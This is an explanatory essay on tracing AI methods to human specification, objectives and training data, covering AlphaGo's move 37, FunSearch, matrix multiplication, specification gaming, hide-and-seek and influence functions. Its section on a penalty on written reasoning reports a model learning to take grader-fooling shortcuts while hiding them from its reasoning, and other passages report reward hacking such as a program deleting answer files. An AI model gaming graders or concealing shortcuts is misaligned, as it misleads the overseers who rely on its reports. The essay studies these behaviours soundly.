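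After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it arrived at several joseki (standard corner sequences) that human professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. AlphaGo could have copied a familiar joseki from human games, but AlphaGo Zero must have discovered it, even if the sequence is centuries old.

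Ladders show the opposite effect. AlphaGo received their outcomes as input, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to learn them. Human beginners learn ladders early, and Silver and colleagues were surprised at how late in training AlphaGo Zero did. Someone who had studied only AlphaGo might have credited its networks with a skill that its designers had supplied.

AlphaGo Zero had a different architecture from AlphaGo as well as no human examples, so the 100–0 score does not show that human examples limited AlphaGo. In a separate test, the new type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm but kept the human games, the handcrafted features and the rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

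Later in 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and called the result AlphaZero. Because pawns move in only one direction, rotating a chessboard does not produce an equivalent position, so the designers dropped the rotations and reflections for all three games. They kept the rules, the scoring, the tree search and a grid-shaped encoding of boards and moves. A later system, MuZero, searched using a learned model of the game instead of a built-in copy of the rules. People still had to supply an environment that enforced the rules and reported the winner.

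### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side toward the center, to press it toward the edge. Players usually make it closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory. One commentator thought move 37 was a mistake.

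*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a repost of an article by Cade Metz in *Wired*, reports that David Silver, who led the project, looked up the program's calculations after the game. The policy network had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. The figure therefore measures how unusual a move is for a human, and such a move may be good or bad.

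The low figure resulted partly from a design choice. The designers guided the search with the policy network that imitated people because it worked better in tests than the version improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. With this network, the search initially gave very little weight to a move that people would not play.

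It could still win that attention. AlphaGo chose its moves by running many simulations, each of which followed a line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation took the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average result in earlier simulations, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior probability, based on the policy network. N counts the earlier simulations through the position, n counts those that tried this move, and c is a constant that the designers set to 5. The second term initially favors moves with a high prior. For each move, the term shrinks when the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others.

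When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged two estimates of the winner, one from the value network and one from a rollout. It used the average to update Q for every move along the line. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose an ordinary move has a prior of 0.3 and a steady value of 0.1, which is a 55% chance of winning. An unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of 0. While the ordinary move gets all the visits, its score after N simulations is 0.1 + 1.5√N/(1 + N), and the unlikely move's score is 0.0005√N. After 10,000 simulations the scores are 0.115 and 0.05. They meet at about 0.107 after roughly 46,000 simulations, and the search then tries the unlikely move for the first time. If the results for that move average 0.2, and early results don't fall far below this, it gets nearly all the simulations that follow and becomes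 the most visited move after about 46,000 more.

The published distributed version had 1,202 processors, and one processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second, so it could have run this many simulations. But the counts are only illustrative, since with a prior of 0.001 the first try would come after only about 900 simulations. AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities before the search used them. In his account, Silver does not say whether one in ten thousand is the figure before or after rescaling, and he does not give the move's value or its number of visits.

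The value network is the most likely source of the high value, because it learned from self-play rather than simply imitating human choices. In the published training method, each game contained one completely random legal move, and the network trained on the position immediately after it. This may have helped by exposing the network to positions that sensible players rarely reach. However, the version that played Lee had a value network trained on fast games played by the whole program, and the published description of that version does not mention random moves. Rollouts supplied half of each evaluation and may also have favored move 37.

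### Would a retrained AlphaGo have played it?

The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that it was not, because training involved chance. AlphaGo trained on randomly drawn human positions, played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and sampled its moves from a probability distribution. A second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have encountered positions that taught it the value of such a move.

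According to the post, the same trained program might not have repeated the move, because the search might not have sampled it. The published search always followed the highest score instead of sampling moves in this way. Chance entered mainly through the rollouts, where it could matter a great deal. In the illustration above, suppose the value network rates the unlikely move at 0.2. If the first rollout ends in a loss, the combined evaluation is (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4, and the search does not return to the move until about 4 million simulations have passed. If the rollout ends in a win, the evaluation is 0.6 and the search tries the move again at once.

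KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learned by self-play, provides some evidence that the move was more than luck. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So a retrained AlphaGo would probably have rated the move well, but it is much less certain to have played it at that moment. Estimating how often it would have done so would require testing many retrained copies on the same position.

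### Searching for programs

Some systems search for a computer program instead of training a network for the task. For DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), people write an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and scores its output, and a skeleton, which contains the routine parts of the solution with one function left blank. A language model takes some of the best functions so far as examples and writes a new one. If the new function scores well, it joins the pool from which the model's next examples come. The language model's weights stay fixed during the search.

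DeepMind used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three lying on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the answer is four. The designers wrote the skeleton of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't form a line with two already chosen. FunSearch only had to find the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, its function produced a set of 512 points, when the largest known set had 496.

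In this case, it is unusually clear what people wrote in. They specified the greedy procedure and the test for success, and the search discovered the priorities. The priorities are expressed in readable code, so a mathematician can look for patterns in them. The language model's contribution is harder to pin down because its training data include a vast amount of human mathematics and programming. A function that looks like a discovery may closely resemble something in that text.

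AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite large blocks of code, not just one function, so it needs less of a fixed skeleton. People still write the evaluator and usually a working first program. The final program may keep some of the first program's structure and replace the rest, which makes it harder to tell how much of the method came from people. Comparing the first and final programs line by line is a practical way to find out.

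### Matrix multiplication, from 2022 to 2026

Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers into a third. Three AI systems have improved on human methods for it, each with less visible human help than the last. The schoolbook method for 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method extends to larger matrices by treating each as a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller ones and repeating this at every level. The number of multiplications for *n*-by-*n* matrices then grows as *n*^2.81, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, compared with *n*^3 for the schoolbook method. Two levels multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications.

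AlphaTensor (2022), a descendant of AlphaZero, looked for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. Its designers turned the search into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the task, and each move subtracts a simple table that stands for one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros are left, and each move loses a point, so the highest-scoring game gives the scheme with the fewest multiplications. The designers also restricted the numbers that a move could use and trained the network partly on artificial problems with known solutions. AlphaTensor found a scheme for 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

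AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and works for ordinary and complex numbers. Its designers supplied a standard program that searches for schemes by gradient descent, along with an evaluator that rewarded schemes with fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve rewrote the search program, and the rewritten program found the scheme. Both the rewritten program and the scheme are discoveries, but people specified a starting point only for the program. Anyone can check the scheme by multiplying it out.

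Neither scheme came near the best theoretical exponent. Using 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices at every level of recursion gives an exponent of about 2.79, while mathematicians had already reached about 2.37 by other means. They hoped the true limit was 2, which would let two matrices be multiplied in almost as few steps as it takes to write them down.

The next advance came from an OpenAI model in 2026. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a paper in early October lowered the exponent to 9/4 for complex numbers. A second paper, on November 24, gives a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 in every number system, and therefore that no method can reach 2. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, *n*³ is a trillion steps, *n*^2.37 is about three billion and *n*^2.25 is one billion.

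Far less is known about what people specified here than in the two earlier cases. People posed the question more than fifty years ago. But the November paper lists its author only as "OpenAI", and the company describes the system behind the October result only as an internal model. Outsiders cannot look up the training data of an unnamed model, and they cannot tell from a finished proof how many hints and failed attempts preceded it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that part of the proof was in a form that a computer can check. This helps establish that the argument is right, but not who thought of it. Later expositions of the method, such as Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, cannot establish that either.

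On the way to its main result, the model proved a new lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this answered a question open since the 1970s, that nobody had asked the model for it, and that two outside mathematicians were the first to notice. If OpenAI's staff overlooked the importance of this step, they probably did not write it into the instructions. This evidence is indirect and concerns only one step, and people may have guided others.

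### A scale from specified to discovered

These cases fall along a scale according to how much of the method people wrote down.

| What people wrote | What the system supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Nothing but the calculation | AlphaGo's tree search |
| A formula and a list of features | The weight of each feature | Samuel's checkers program |
| An evaluator and most of a program | One missing function | FunSearch on cap sets |
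| An evaluator and a first program | A substantially rewritten program | AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication |
| The rules, the search and the training set-up | The judgment that guides the search | AlphaGo Zero |
| The training set-up and solved examples | The whole procedure | The transformers that learned to sort |
| The training set-up and a question | A method devised while the system is running | OpenAI's unit distance proof |

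Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he developed at IBM from the 1950s, scored a position by adding up features such as the lead in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel wrote the list of features, and the program adjusted the weights through experience. It could give a feature more weight than he had expected, but it could not invent a feature missing from his list. AlphaGo Zero's network had no such list, so it had to form its own features.

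The scale applies to parts of a system rather than whole systems, so AlphaGo's search and its successor's judgment are in different rows. A lower row does not mean a better or more original method. The sorting transformers are near the bottom even though one of their algorithms is familiar.

The last row needs a different kind of explanation from the others. A language model's weights don't change while it works out a proof, so training alone cannot explain why it produced that proof rather than another. An explanation must also include the question people posed, the intermediate text the model wrote and any random choices along the way. Move 37 also depended on both training and later computation. Training produced networks that rated the move differently, and a search during the game selected it.

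## Asking what the objective requires

After listing the parts of the method that people built into the system, an investigator can ask how much of the rest follows from the objective. This involves identifying the best-scoring solutions and checking how many of them use the method. The objective requires the method if all of them use it, permits it if only some do, and opposes it if none do. The objective alone explains a method only when it requires it, since any training that reaches a top score will then produce that method. Some image generators make new images even though their objective opposes this, since they would score best by copying their training images.

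A robot on a 3-by-3 grid can illustrate the test. It starts in the bottom left cell, has to reach the top right cell, and loses one point for each step up, down, left or right. The six shortest routes each take two steps right and two steps up, in some order, and score −4. All six include two steps up, so the objective requires those. Four pass through the center cell, so the objective permits that. None includes a step left, so the objective opposes that. If the robot crosses the center, the reward alone can't explain why, because going around the edge scores the same.

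A small change to the reward can change these answers. Suppose the designer tries to guide the robot by giving it 3 points every time it enters the center, with a limit of 100 steps per game. Crossing the center and finishing now scores 3 − 4 = −1. Stepping in and out of the center until time runs out scores 50 × 3 − 100 = 50, and no route that finishes can match it. The best policies now need steps away from the goal, which lowered the score under the first objective. Subtracting 3 points whenever the robot leaves the center would fix this, since a round trip would then earn no net bonus. Researchers call a bonus potential-based if, like this corrected one, it equals the difference between the values of two positions, and such bonuses leave the best policies unchanged.

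### The objective as written

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case of the same mistake, in an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the agent also earned a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it could earn more by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The web page *Specification Gaming* puts its score at roughly 20% above that of human players, although it never finished a race. The circling is easy to understand as a way to collect points, though it makes no sense as racing. This is an example of specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the designers meant.

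Researchers had been telling each other such stories for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from people who evolve designs on a computer. The computer scores each design with a fitness function, which serves as the objective, then copies the high scorers with random changes and repeats.

In 1994 Karl Sims used this technique to evolve virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid towers that fell over. A tower that falls flat with its base in place moves its center sideways by half its height, so taller towers score higher. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

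Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold. The new top scorers had a heavy head on a long pole, and they tipped over head first so that the foot of the pole swung up.

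In another case, researchers tested GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by random edits and selection, on a broken sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, candidate programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers stored in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

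The objective explains more in some of these cases than in others. The boat earned more reward by circling than by racing, so its objective worked against the behavior the designers wanted. But a properly repaired sorting program would have passed the same tests as the one that returned an empty list, so the tests cannot explain why GenProg arrived at the empty list. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, which would make random edits likely to find the loophole first.

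For most real problems, nobody can list all the best solutions, but an investigator can compare the method with known alternatives. If an alternative scores higher, the method isn't among the best solutions. If one scores the same, the objective doesn't require the method. Failing to find such an alternative proves much less, since an untried one may do as well or better.

### What the simulator supplies

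A solution's score also depends on the simulation used to evaluate it. Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps with Euler's method, which treats velocity as constant during each step. For an ideal weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + *a*² at every step, where *a* is the number of radians the oscillation advances per step. Over 100 steps, the energy grows by about 1% if *a* = 0.01 and by about 170% if *a* = 0.1. Errors of this kind added energy to fast movements, and the fitness function rewarded the resulting speed.

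The reward can be separated more fully from the simulated world in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each time step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the arena lost 10 points. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents were not directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

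| Games played | New strategy | What it uses in the simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Walls block the view |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes | Agents can move boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | Agents can move ramps and climb over walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | Only the team that locked an object can unlock it |
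| About 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the forts | Agents can push themselves along while standing on a box |
| About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Seekers cannot unlock the boxes |

The last count comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). In the fifth strategy, box surfing, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box goes with it. This works because the simulator applies an agent's movement force whether or not the agent is touching the ground. A person standing on a crate couldn't move it this way because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

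The reward explains why seekers gain from getting into a fort, and the simulator's rule for movement explains why riding a box gets them inside. Someone who knew only the reward could have predicted that seekers would benefit from some new way in, but not that they would ride boxes.

In a game, the best solution also depends on what the opponent does. A ramp was of little use to seekers until the hiders built something to climb over, and seekers had no reason to surf until the hiders locked the ramps away. Each new strategy in the table made a different response effective for the other team, though the reward function stayed the same.

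Baker and colleagues also varied the arena without changing the reward. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared, even when each team had only one member. Without walls, the agents reached four stages when team sizes ranged from one to three. When every team had one member, they reached only two, and the hiders ran away holding boxes as movable shields. The amount of experience behind each network update also mattered. With batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents went through every stage, but with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 they never learned to lock the ramps. The hiders in those runs would still have gained from locking the ramps once seekers used them, so a high-scoring method can be missing because training did not find it.

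### A penalty on written reasoning

A training objective can differ from what its designers intended. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google concluded that a model under such a penalty may learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up, and cited the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

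Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did not feed into any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

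Made-up rewards show why this could happen. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point from the grader, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. Without the penalty, a shortcut earns 1 whether or not the model mentions it, so the objective permits either mention or silence. With the penalty, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, an honest attempt 0.6, and a silent shortcut 1. The designers wanted honesty to earn the most, but the objective now requires silence about shortcuts. Only a penalty that also caught silent shortcuts, or a grader that could not be fooled, would favor the honest attempt.

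Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The evidence that the penalty also caused the 26% increase is weaker, because a model can get better at fooling a grader during training without any penalty on its reasoning.

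### Predicting a strategy beforehand

All these explanations came after someone had seen the behavior, so hindsight may make them seem better than they are, as it may have influenced the verdicts on the unit distance proof. Lehman and colleagues warn about this bias. A critic can object that such explanations would be more convincing if people regularly made them in advance.

The hide-and-seek experiment gives this objection some support. The researchers wrote the reward and designed the arena, yet they believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building but not box surfing. OpenAI said there were some strategies that "we did not know our environment supported."

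Theory can sometimes predict that a loophole exists without identifying it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* compares the reward that designers care about with the reward they use in training. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the training reward while lowering the reward designers care about. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair of rewards that rank policies differently is hackable, unless one is constant. This result doesn't show which change of policy is harmful or whether training will produce it.

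Models often don't learn to exploit a loophole in their reward, so knowing that the loophole exists is not enough to predict that a particular model will use it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than they had expected to make models learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used do not readily generalize exploits from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of exploits, the GPT-OSS family generalized much more readily.

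The best reply to the critic is that an explanation based on the objective can be tested. If a strategy exists because of a certain term in the reward, changing that term and retraining should change the strategy. Sims's falling towers lost their advantage when he let the creatures settle first. Packt Hub reports that without a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders would occasionally grab a box and run away with it endlessly, which is a good reason for the 10-point penalty.

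Baker and colleagues also tried to steer the agents toward particular new strategies. In one variant, hiders could earn extra points by eating food near the center of the arena, but only while they were all hidden. The researchers wanted to know whether hiders would move their forts to the food, and the hiders did. In a second variant, each piece of food vanished when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one when the square's sides were a sixth or a fifth as long as the arena's. When its sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort.

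In a third variant, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes. This completely surprised the researchers, although it is easy to explain afterward, since a trapped seeker collects nothing. The hiders still trapped the seekers when the researchers altered or removed a penalty for standing near the arena's walls.

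Explanations from the objective thus seem more useful for predicting which strategies a change will remove than which will replace them. Predicting that a known strategy will lose its advantage only requires examining that strategy, while predicting its replacement means comparing every strategy the simulated world allows, including those nobody has thought of. Krcah's second fitness function removed the advantage of standing still, as he intended, but he did not foresee the pole that tipped over.

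### When many solutions score the same

When an objective has several best solutions, knowing them all would not tell us which one training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The definition includes near-ties because training usually stops close to the best score without reaching it. By this standard, both sorting algorithms described earlier do about equally well, even though one fails on rare lists.

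D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate *β* and an average infectious period *D*. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Case counts from this period are enough to estimate that difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. A disease with *β* = 1.25 per day and *D* = 1 day grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with *β* = 0.35 per day and *D* = 10 days, so both fit the early data equally well. But about 2% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 36% at the peak of the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial value of *D*.

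The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

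Language models varied in a similar way. The researchers trained 100 versions of a model called BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed about equally well with human judgments. They then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender matched US employment figures, and the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The task did not determine how much a model should rely on gender, so the seeds affected how much each version did.

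D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures in which the data leave no such freedom. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink may reflect information missing from the photograph, such as the doctor's examination of the patient. If so, a network would have to use the ink to predict the labels in that dataset as well as possible. The objective and data together would then require a method that fails on patients whom no doctor has yet examined.

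Retraining with different seeds is a practical way to tell the two situations apart. If equally good copies differ in some behavior, the objective does not require it. If the copies agree, that is weaker evidence that it does, because the architecture or the learning rule may favor the same solution every time. If the robot on the grid always tried going right first and up second, every copy would follow the bottom edge, even though five other routes score just as well.

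## Tracing the method to the training data

When an objective permits several methods, the training data may determine which one the system learns. To show this, an investigator has to find the examples responsible and show that the system would have behaved differently without them. Searching the data for text that matches the output takes the least compute. Influence functions estimate what would change if an example were missing. Retraining the system without the example gives the strongest evidence but takes the most compute.

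### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tool uses a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase takes about 42 comparisons.

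For each point in the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the passages that are long or contain rare words and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

A match can show that a phrase isn't new. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo also solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and one line of its solution, which calculates the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in data from the last stage of its training. The model had probably learned such calculations from examples like this one. The match doesn't explain how the model came to use this calculation for the problem.

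Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output. The model may have learned the same words elsewhere or put them together itself. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged passage may not occur anywhere in the corpus. If one document contains "find the smallest remaining" and another contains "smallest remaining number and copy it", a user could see a complete sorting instruction that neither document gives.

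A search can also miss a method that the corpus describes in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on programs with changed names but the same method. OLMoTrace could still match very short pieces, but it did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens because each new name broke the match.

It also matters which part of an answer matches the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers on moral questions to its training data and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. But a short decision has few tokens that could match, so these shares don't show that the model reached its decisions independently of its data.

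### Estimating the influence of one example

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from training. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The estimate is

change in output ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example).

Here g(example) is the gradient of the error on the example, and g(output) is the gradient of the output. H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights change. In a network, each gradient is a list with one number per weight, and H is a square table with a row and a column for each weight. In a model with one weight, all three are single numbers.

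One example is a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, fitted to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6), with half the squared error as each point's loss. The best *w* is the sum of the products *xy* (23) divided by the sum of the squares *x*² (14). This gives *w* ≈ 1.643 and a prediction of 6.57 at *x* = 4. The first two points lie exactly on the line *y* = *x*, so removing the third gives *w* = 1 and a prediction of 4.00.

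The influence function estimates this drop without refitting the line. At *x* = 3 the fitted line is 1.07 too low, so the gradient of the third point's error is −1.07 × 3 ≈ −3.21. The Hessian is 14, and the prediction at *x* = 4 rises by 4 for each unit of *w*. The estimated change is 4 × (1/14) × (−3.21) ≈ −0.92, which gives a new prediction of 5.65. The true change is −2.57, almost three times as large.

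The gap arises because the formula uses the Hessian of the full data. The third point contributes 3² = 9 of the 14, and that 9 should be removed with the point. Using the remaining 5 gives 4 × (1/5) × (−3.21) ≈ −2.57, which is exactly right. The influence function measures the effect of giving a point very slightly less weight and extrapolates at the same rate to removing it completely.

The error is smaller when each example is a tiny part of the data. With 1,000 copies of each point, removing one copy of (3,6) lowers the Hessian only from 14,000 to 13,991, and the estimate is off by less than 0.1%. But if we remove all 1,000 copies and add up their estimated influences, the relative error is as large as it was with one copy of each point. A method that a network learned from thousands of similar documents is closer to the second case.

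The estimates can rank the points correctly even when they misstate the size of each effect. The estimated effects of removing the three original points are +0.18, +0.73 and −0.92, while the true effects are +0.20, +1.03 and −2.57. The third point has the largest effect by either measure.

Neural networks add further problems. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which builds the Hessian from much smaller tables for each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but training usually stops before that, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. Chance differences between training runs can also obscure the effect of a single example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in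 which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data.

### Facts and procedures in pretraining

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to investigate whether a model that solves a simple math problem is repeating an answer it has seen. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

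Ranking all the training data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens, and looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential ones. They found answers to factual questions 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but answers to reasoning questions only 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps did appear in sampled documents outside the top 500, so the result wasn't simply due to answers missing from the sample.

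The documents that influenced reasoning often showed how to solve the same kind of problem. For slope questions, code or equations for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the reasoning on one question also tended to influence the reasoning on others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving stored solutions.

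The models might instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were clearly relevant, and partly because control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't produce the same pattern. They also left out the effects of fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, and they calculated influence through only some of each network's weights. Their study supports an explanation of simple, familiar procedures, but a new proof might depend on its sources differently.

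### Retraining without the examples

Retraining a model without some of its data measures the effect of that data instead of estimating it. Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test influence functions on small language models similar to GPT-2. They chose a grammatical pattern, trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained the pattern, and checked that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether influence functions would identify the removed sentences.

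One pattern concerned words such as "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence 86% of the time. A model trained without the relevant sentences did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that the first model learned the pattern from those sentences.

The influence functions had mixed success. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself".

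Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Removing the sentences that supported such facts from a Wikipedia model's training data lowered its accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The removals also had side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital, because it has one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

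These tests use small models, and influence functions may find factual sources more reliably in large ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the passages with the most influence on a factual answer often don't state the fact, but that this happens less in larger models. Researchers also disagree about what an attribution method should find. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), some tests check whether a method predicts the outputs of retrained models, while others check whether it finds known supporting passages. A method could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second if a model's answer depended on passages that don't state it.

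Retraining a model without some of its data can also be misleading. Suppose a model learned a procedure from two textbooks, either of which would have been enough to teach it. Removing just one has no effect. So if a retrained model still learns the method, the removed data were not necessary, but they may still have contributed to the original run.

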